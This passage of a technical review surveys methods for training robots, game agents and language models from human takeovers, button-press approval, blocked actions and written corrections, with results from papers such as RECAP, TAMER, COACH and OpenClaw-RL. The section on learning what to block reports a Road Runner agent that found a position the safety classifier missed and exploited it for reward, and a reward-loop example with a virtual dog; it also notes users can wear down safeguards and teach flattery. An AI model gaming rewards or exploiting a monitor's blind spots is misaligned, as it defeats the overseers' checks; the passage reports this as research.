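Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and $V$ is the value function's prediction. Suppose it predicts 1,000 more steps, so $V(o_t)$ is −1,000. If it predicts 900 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000, or 50. If it still predicts 1,000, the robot has made no progress and the advantage is −50.

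RECAP uses these numbers through a technique called advantage conditioning. The policy trains by imitation on all the data, including failures, but each action has a text label, which is positive if the advantage is above a threshold and negative if it isn't. For most jobs, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. When the robot is running, the program supplies the positive label, and the policy produces the kind of action that went with better progress. Unlike algorithms such as PPO, the technique doesn't need the probability of each action, which this type of model doesn't readily provide. On the same laundry data, a version of PPO did much worse.

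Human corrections always receive the positive label, whatever their estimated advantage. This assumes that operators correct the robot well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts don't do so consistently.

Compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations of each job, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and varied laundry. Box assembly also doubled its successes per hour, but only after a second round of data collection, because it got slower in the first. The espresso robot worked for 13 hours straight.

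The gains can't be divided between reinforcement learning and corrections, because the researchers did not train the robot on any task both with and without them. Reinforcement learning clearly helped by itself on a simpler laundry task, folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot practised without corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised its successes per hour by about 50%. The larger gains on espresso came from 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections, and those on varied laundry came from 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections.

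In another test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so the result can't show what reinforcement learning achieves alone.

Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find by chance. They expect corrections to help less with finer points such as speed, because a takeover disrupts the movement. On the simpler laundry task, the robot became almost as fast as the operators, and they then found it hard to correct the robot.

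### ReF-HIL: a faster method in 2026

ReF-HIL, published in September 2026, aims to shorten training by using takeovers in all three ways. It learns a separate estimate of value from successful human behaviour, and discourages the critic from rating a humanlike action below that estimate. It lowers the value of up to ten robot actions that preceded each takeover. It also draws a boundary around the kinds of action that people have taken in similar situations. The policy can search for better actions within this boundary, but training pulls it back towards human behaviour if it goes outside.

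Luo, Wang and colleagues compared ReF-HIL with three other methods on a real robot arm. One of them, SiLRI, adjusts how closely the robot must imitate people based on how uncertain their interventions are. Every method started with the same 20 demonstrations for each task, and each final policy made 60 attempts without help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
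| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a cable with two branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task. HIL-SERL's results are surprising given its perfect scores in 2024, when it also beat HG-DAgger easily. The most likely reason is that it had less training time here, though the robot and tasks also differed. Copying corrections may improve performance sooner, while reinforcement learning may take longer but eventually perform better.

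A smaller experiment supports the second half of that explanation. On the cable task, the researchers added a penalty for departing from a reference action learned from people, even inside the boundary. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it, although each figure comes from a single training run. Removing the boundary reduced success on the cable task by 18 percentage points but raised success on the gear task from 95% to 100%.

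### Where takeover works, and the missing comparison

Most attempts at the tasks in these studies last from a few seconds to ten minutes, and someone can put the parts back and start again. A person can usually see a failure coming in time to act, and has controls good enough to do better than the robot. Success is clear enough for a camera or a quick human judgment to supply the reward. An essay has no sign of success as clear as a plug fully in its socket, and its faults may be apparent only to someone who reads to the end.

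People could compare two attempts at inserting a plug, just as they compare essays in RLHF. None of these six papers tests a policy trained on such comparisons. Their baselines are imitation methods and other forms of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO need too much labelling for real-time control, but they didn't measure this. They tried DPO's loss function only on the labels inferred from takeovers. Amin and colleagues mention earlier work that used DPO to improve how robots pick up and place objects, but don't compare RECAP with it.

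Existing results are good evidence that takeovers improve on plain demonstrations, but they don't show whether an hour of takeovers teaches a robot more than an hour of comparisons. A fair test would give two groups of people the same robot, the same demonstrations and the same number of hours. One group would take over when the robot went wrong, while the other would watch pairs of attempts and choose the better one. The hours would have to include watching and resetting as well as time at the controls. The test would then run both policies without human help.

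## Live approval, disapproval and blocked actions

In live approval, a person watches the learner act and gives evaluative feedback by pressing one button for good and another for bad. The person only needs to be able to tell, from moment to moment, whether the learner is doing well, so someone who couldn't take over from a robot may still be able to give this feedback. A person can also block a disastrous action before the learner carries it out.

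### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It repeats three steps:

1. The program checks whether the person has pressed a button since the last action. A press becomes a positive or negative number, $h$.
2. If there was a press, a model $\hat H(s, a)$ compares $h$ with its own prediction for the action just taken and moves the prediction closer. If there was none, the model stays the same, because the person may have stopped paying attention.
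3. The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal.

$\hat H$ resembles the reward model in RLHF, since both predict human judgements. But a reinforcement learner tries to maximise the total reward over all future steps, while a TAMER agent considers only the next signal. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences before judging it, so the agent doesn't need to add them up.

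Maximising total praise can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose a trainer teaches a virtual dog to walk four squares to a door, giving +1 for each step towards it and nothing for each step away. Walking straight to the door earns 4 and ends the exercise. Pacing back and forth earns 1 every two steps indefinitely, so an agent that maximises total reward will pace. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) write in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that treating human feedback as a reward commonly leads to such loops. A TAMER agent would walk to the door, because a step towards it always has the higher predicted signal.

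TAMER doesn't need random exploration if the trainer knows what to look for. Repeated presses of the "bad" button lower the feedback predicted for the current action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent then tries that one.

In Knox and Stone's experiments, live approval gave agents a fast start on two tasks, but in Tetris it led to much lower final scores than other learning programs reached. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gather enough speed to climb out. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program. The Tetris trainers were told to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, whereas an earlier learning program had needed 120 games to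 reach 50. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. On Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better on average than a well-tuned reinforcement learning program for the first five attempts, and about as well after that.

### Matching a press to an action

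A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so it is usually clear which move the trainer's feedback refers to. The Mountain Car agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds, so the agent has already taken another action by the time the feedback arrives.

TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among recent actions, according to how likely the person is to have meant each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press. A quarter of the possible delays fall in that interval, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two actions before that get 37.5% each.

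Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a deep neural network, so that it could learn from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. For each press and each recent action, the network reduces

$$w\,\big[\hat H(s, a) - h\big]^2$$

where $w$ is the probability that the press referred to that action. Trainers tended to wait until they could see how many pins had fallen, which was typically two to four seconds after the important move. Warnell and colleagues therefore allowed delays of up to four seconds. When they tried a distribution that favoured shorter delays, as Knox and Stone had suggested, the agents scored lower.

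A deep network usually needs far more data than one person can supply. Warnell and colleagues first trained the image-processing part of the network without human input, teaching it to compress and reconstruct images from random play. They also stored every press and trained on it repeatedly, because a 15-minute session produced only about a thousand presses.

Nine people each practiced for 10 minutes and then trained a Bowling agent for 15. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The average agent passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. Neither the original TAMER, given the same images, nor two standard reinforcement learning programs, given the same time, learned anything useful. The agents could outplay their trainers because judging a throw in Bowling is much easier than making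 a good one. The study tested only this game, though, and its score is visible within seconds of each throw.

### Praise that depends on past performance

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given situation deserves the same signal throughout training. Knox and Stone already suspected in 2009 that trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog was either bad (it walked over the green squares), alright (it took a detour around them) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the detour. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

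People praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. For the first step of the detour, they gave an average of +9.8 to the previously bad dog, −10.8 to the previously good dog, and −18.3 to the dog that had always taken the detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback behaves like an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The second action has an advantage of about +1 while the dog nearly always takes the first, but about −1 once the dog has learned to take the third. The third action's advantage shrinks to zero as the dog adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less praise as training goes on.

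Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the person's signal $f_t$ in place of an estimated advantage:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise therefore always makes an action more likely, and disapproval always makes it less likely. Suppose a policy has one adjustable preference for each of two actions and takes the first 70% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, a signal of +1 for the first action raises its probability to about 81%, and a signal of −1 lowers it to about 56%.

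TAMER can make a robot less likely to repeat an action the trainer has just praised. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of quick presses, which added up to a large signal. Suppose, for illustration, that the predicted signal is 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stays, and the trainer presses "good" once, for +1. TAMER treats 1 as the correct value for staying and lowers its prediction, perhaps to 2. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot drives off. This happened consistently with the real robot.

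COACH also has to account for the delay between an action and the trainer's feedback. On the robot, it applied each button press to the action from 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to those before it. For an ordinary press, the weight halved about every half second. For a special +4 button, the weight took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The best delay setting varies with the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, settled on about one second.

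The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned three, but failed at the two that involved combining earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, so the test doesn't show how well an ordinary user could train the robot.

The advantage is also only an approximation of how people judge. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH settles on a locally optimal policy if the feedback equals the advantage, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a variant of it. But people punished the dog that took the same detour every time, even though repeating its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero. They seem to have expected improvement. The experiment is good evidence that people don't judge by a fixed standard, but weaker evidence that they judge by the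 advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods.

### Learning what to block

Disapproval arrives after the action, which is too late if the action was disastrous. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person check each action before it took effect. If it would cause a catastrophe, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the learner received a penalty. Meanwhile, the program recorded which actions the person blocked and trained a classifier on these records. The classifier then took over the blocking permanently, with its threshold set to stop some safe actions rather than let a dangerous one through. (Where people can define the danger in advance, a formal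 rule can do the blocking instead.)

Two of the researchers did the blocking, for about four and a half hours per game, with the games slowed down. The classifier then watched over another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. They chose catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
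| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

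In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote. Dying at the right moment sends the player back over part of the first level, where the agent could earn more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. The classifier evidently didn't recognise the danger in this unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the classifier. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death every 10,000 frames. A learner that gains from catastrophes will in effect search for the classifier's mistakes, so good accuracy on past actions doesn't guarantee safety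 later.

Agents that received large penalties but weren't blocked also kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, the cause was probably catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts became rarer when the researchers ended training, and stopped when the agent also always chose its most probable action. Blocking therefore has to continue while an agent is still learning.

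### The cost of waiting for mistakes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a classifier as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person spends on each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

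Training the classifier to recognise the forbidden zone, a strip of the Pong screen, took little human time because the agent attempted catastrophes often at first. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 111 days without a break or 333 eight-hour days. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers consider the limit of human speed, it would have taken about 14 days without a break.

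Some dangers are also hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all of those frames would take a year or more, and conclude that their method would not scale to harder games. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, while a person is there to block them. Another option is to call the person only in risky or unfamiliar situations, as ThriftyDAgger does, but this would prevent every catastrophe only if the program recognised every new danger.

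Blocking an action at the last moment can be too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) have the learner build a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Before each action, the program uses this model to simulate several steps ahead, and a group of classifiers checks the predicted situations. If a predicted situation looks too dangerous, a planner picks a safer action while there is still time. In five simulated tasks, this method learned from less experience and caused fewer catastrophes than the methods it was compared with. However, it relies on accurate predictions and still needs examples of danger.

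### Tests with more people

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms that were published between 2012 and 2024. The review found that fewer than half of these algorithms had been tested with anyone other than their authors.

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or the algorithms. These trainers gave continuous ratings, from bad to good, by hovering a mouse pointer over a window instead of pressing buttons. The program added the ratings to the game's own reward. After ten minutes, a network that had learned to predict the trainer's ratings replaced the trainer.

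In two maze games, one about finding treasure and the other about catching an opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an updated Deep TAMER. The two performed similarly in a version of Bowling. GUIDE had an advantage in the comparison because it also used the game's reward, while Deep TAMER learned only from the human signals. People who did better on tests of skills such as mental rotation trained better agents, so even a simple rating seems to require some skill.

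Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused these recordings and found that people often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour at different times. The raters' standards may have shifted, though inattention could produce the same pattern. Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings given within about five seconds of each other, and counted nearly equal ratings as ties. Ten ratings in that time make 45 pairs. A reward model can learn from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in RLHF, without anyone comparing recorded clips.

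With the 15 trainers who scored highest on the cognitive tests, this produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure game. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair, and trained new reward models on the result. This version did best overall, and in both maze games it beat a reward that experts designed by hand. But in the maze games, each agent used about eight hours of human feedback, compared with ten minutes under GUIDE. The extra data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because putting everyone's ratings into a single reward model worked less well in those games.

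Who decides when to give feedback also matters. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot carried them around the participants. About half could open a thumbs-up or thumbs-down menu whenever they wanted, and the rest saw it after every third delivery. The prompted group gave more ratings (9.2 per person against 5.2), and 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. But the unprompted ratings were a much better guide to how safe people later said they had felt.

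The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs-up. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four more people who never gave feedback, a risk when feedback is optional. Their robot followed a fixed navigation program, and Ji and Chen continued training saved agents from the GUIDE study without new human feedback. Both studies therefore provide more evidence about the feedback people give than about how well a new group of people could train an agent live.

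## Corrections in words and edits to a language model's answers

In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and a language model replies "YES, water is wet." The user then writes "I said YES or NO only," which makes it clear that the extra words were the mistake and that the model should have written just "YES". A thumbs-down would count against the whole reply, including the "YES", and wouldn't show whether the user objected to the fact, the tone or the length.

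Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much such detail can be worth. Their learner has to find a hidden solution with $L$ steps, choosing from $K$ options at each step. They measure difficulty by roughly how many attempts can still teach the learner something new in the worst case:

| What the learner hears after an attempt | Difficulty grows with | With 5 steps and 10 options |
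|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $K^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $K \times L$ | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | $L$ | 5 |
| Every correct step | A constant | 1 |

The last column leaves out constant factors. The proofs also assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback isn't systematically misleading, so they show the potential value of a correction rather than the actual value of a hurried user's complaint.

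Developers have three main ways to turn a correction into a change in the model's weights. They can train on a model's revision of the answer, treat the corrected text as preferred to the original, or use self-distillation, which measures how the correction changes the probability of each word in the original answer.

### Training on a revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, one hired annotator chose the better of two machine-written summaries, commented on the worst fault of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A language model used the comment to write five revisions of the third summary, then picked the one that seemed to follow the comment best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone.

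Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the annotators' ideal summaries, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers also trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. This beat every fine-tuned model. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, raters preferred the result to human-written summaries 50.8% of the time, although that figure comes from a separate round of rating. Corrections and comparisons therefore seem to have taught the models different things. However, picking the best of 64 requires generating 64 summaries for each one a user sees.

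Raters preferred the annotators' ideal summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had used the Reddit users' summaries as demonstrations. Models trained to imitate the annotators' summaries still wrote much worse summaries than the annotators did.

The revision step was the weak point. The chosen revision addressed the annotator's main complaint only 57% of the time, so many training examples probably still contained the fault the annotator had pointed out. A model that revised without seeing the complaint fixed the fault 31% of the time. Smaller models could barely revise. When told to remove certain words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

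Asking for more precise comments is one way to get better revisions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked and give reasons. The model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. The researchers paired each new version of the answer with the previous one and treated the new version as preferred. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers.

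### Treating an edit as a preference

People who use a model to draft emails often edit the draft. Most stop once it is good enough to send, so the edited email may still be far from ideal. Coactive learning assumes only that the edited email is better than the model's draft.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, describe the quality of an edit with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

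$$R(\bar y) - R(y) \ge \alpha\,\big(R(y^*) - R(y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's draft, $\bar y$ is the edited version, $y^*$ is the best possible answer, and $R$ is the score the user privately gives each. Suppose the draft scores 4 out of 10 and the best answer scores 10. An edit that raises the score to 7 closes half the gap, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The learner never sees these scores. Tucker and colleagues prove a limit on how far its answers can fall short of the best ones on average. The limit is inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so halving the share of the gap that edits close doubles the limit. The limit also rises with the amount by which bad edits miss the required improvement.

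The CoRLL algorithm shows the user a draft, pairs it with the user's edited version, and updates the model with DPO. Like a demonstration, an edit can introduce something the model wouldn't have written.

GPT-4 preferred CoRLL's summaries to the starting model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model that learned from choices between two of its own summaries. For helpful answers to general requests, the figures were 59% and 54%. CoRLL did equally well when the researchers included edits that made the text worse, even though these eventually made up more than a third of the feedback on summaries.

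These experiments used simulated edits, not edits by people. In the comparison with RLHF, the "edits" were new answers. A better-trained model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the program used the lowest-scoring one that still scored higher than the draft. CoRLL therefore had access to another model's writing, which probably accounts for much of its lead. CoRLL still improved in a more realistic test, in which the better model rewrote only the last few words of each draft.

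*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on a user's edits. Developers can treat an edit as a preference for the new text over the original, fine-tune on the edited text, or count the changes and train the model to reduce that number. The paper analyses all three in theory and tests the first two. Its theory predicts that fine-tuning on edited text works well when edits bring the answer most of the way to the ideal, whereas preference training depends less on how thorough the editor is.

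In the tests, a language model played two kinds of editor, each with hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". The thorough editor applied all the preferences every time, and the partial editor applied only some of them. The table shows how much editing a thorough editor then had to do after training, as the number of words changed divided by the length of the model's answer:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
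|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on the draft and the edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As predicted, fine-tuning on a partial editor's summaries hardly helped. Training with DPO on a thorough editor's edits made summaries worse, possibly because models trained this way tended to repeat themselves. Combining the two methods worked far better on summaries but not on emails. The last row shows results for a program that tries the three trained models on real requests and increasingly favours the one whose answers need the least editing. It was never the best option, but its largest gap from the best one was smaller than any other method's.

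### Self-distillation from a user's reply

Most users reply to a model's answer without editing it or being paid to describe its faults. Kleine Buening and colleagues train models on these replies using Shenfeld and colleagues' technique for learning from demonstrations, with the user's next message in place of the demonstration.

The program shows the model the conversation up to its answer again, this time with the user's reply attached and an instruction to use it as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program only reads off the probability it now gives to each token of the old one. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token number $i$ and $q_i$ is the new one, the signal for that token is

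$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.8, but gives it 0.1 after seeing the complaint "I said YES or NO only." The natural logarithms are about −0.22 and −2.30, so the signal is about −2.08, and training makes the comma and the extra words it introduces less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.41, and training makes it more likely.

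This signal comes from trying to make the model behave as if it had already read the reply. At any point in the answer, let $p(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ without the reply and $q(v)$ its probability with it. The KL divergence between them is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\big[\log p(v) - \log q(v)\big]$$

Training holds $q$ fixed and changes $p$ to reduce this sum. The derivative of the sum has two parts. One is the sum of the changes in $p(v)$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. Since the change in $p(v)$ equals $p(v)$ times the change in $\log p(v)$, the other part is

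$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[A(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v)\big], \qquad A(v) = \log q(v) - \log p(v)$$

Moving against this derivative raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers it for those with a negative signal. COACH, the algorithm for training with praise and punishment, makes the same kind of update, but its signal comes from a person's button press. Here, the model computes a separate signal for every token from a single sentence.

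The method works only if the model follows the instruction to use the reply as guidance. People are more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer than after a short one. If the model instead predicted which answer had come before the complaint, it would give the wordy answer a higher probability, and training would reinforce the wordiness the person complained about.

When the user's reply has nothing to do with the model's answer, the signals should be close to zero. The researchers checked this with examples such as a user who asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", where almost nothing changed.

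### Results from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection selected for signs that users were reacting to the answers. Each of the about 50,000 training examples contained a user's reply, the answer before it and the earlier conversation. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to general requests, IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and ArenaHard has one set of hard problems, mostly maths and coding, and another of creative writing tasks.

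| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard problems | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B after fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

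Most of the gains are small. The smallest model had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, and the only notable fall, on hard problems. With a random sample of conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B improved less, and its score on hard problems fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The users in these conversations were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models being trained. The training data was therefore off-policy, and the models learned from complaints about mistakes they might never have made. Live use would avoid this problem, so these results may underestimate the method. The gains did not come from copying the logged answers, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But the researchers didn't compare self-distillation with training on revised answers or preference pairs from the same conversations, so the results don't show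 whether it is the best of the three methods.

The same method adapted quickly to individual tastes. For a user who liked concise, casual answers written for beginners, Qwen3-4B's new answers beat its original ones more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's tastes reversed, the model soon adapted. All these users were simulated by language models, which keep to their assigned preferences and comment on them far more reliably than people do.

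Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, obtained similar results with newer models, again with simulated users. They object that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences a model has learned. Their system writes guesses about the user in plain language, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence accumulates. The model sees these guesses during both training and use. The best version raised the win rate against the original models from 84.5–89% to 88–92%. Perhaps more usefully, people can read the guesses and spot wrong ones.

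Users can also teach a model bad habits, deliberately or not. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to wear down a model's safeguards. A related danger is that models tend to learn flattery from users' approval.

### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

An AI agent that works on someone's computer gets feedback from both people and programs. A user may write "you should have checked the file first", or a test may fail. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of feedback to keep training an agent while people work with it.

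A separate judge model rates each action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), based on the action and what happened next. The majority rating becomes the evaluative signal. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply or program output, it rewrites the correction as a short hint. The system then compares the model's token probabilities with and without the hint to get the directive signal. "Thanks, looks good" gives only an evaluative signal, while the remark about the file gives both. Training adds the losses from the two signals.

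Training can become unstable if a hint changes the model's predictions too sharply. The system therefore writes several hints and chooses the one that least changes the model's set of most likely tokens. It also caps the size of the change in log-probability. With the cap of 1 used for personal agents, the −2.08 in the earlier example would become −1.

In the main experiment, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework without obvious signs of AI, such as bold text, the assistant wanted detailed marking, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated these wishes in the first message. The measure was how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row:

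| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative and directive signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The directive signal was by far the slowest on its own, even though it carried more information each time, because many replies contained no usable correction. Combining it with the evaluative signal helped only when the hints were good. In a test with a larger model, picking hints at random took 16.1 sessions, about the same as using no hints (15.8).

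For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes, but it was faster when all three users shared a model. Each figure is an average of only five runs. The users' wishes were simple enough for a program to check by looking for bold text or counting words, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would learn subtler ones.

### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

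Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine written criticism with an ordinary reward. A model answers a question, a critic explains what is wrong, and the model tries again. They aim to improve the first answer, since users rarely want to correct a model before it becomes useful, but training on the whole exchange with standard reinforcement learning mostly improved the second.

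One of Song and colleagues' methods trains the model to give its second answer on the first try. The size of the update depends on the reward for the second answer minus the average reward for the first answers. If every second answer is right but only a quarter of the first ones were, each second answer gets a signal of 0.75. Subtracting the second answers' own average reward, as is usual, would give zero, so the model would learn nothing when the criticism worked best. They call this self-distillation, although it is closer to training on revised answers than to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. Song and colleagues' other method also trains the model to predict the criticism.

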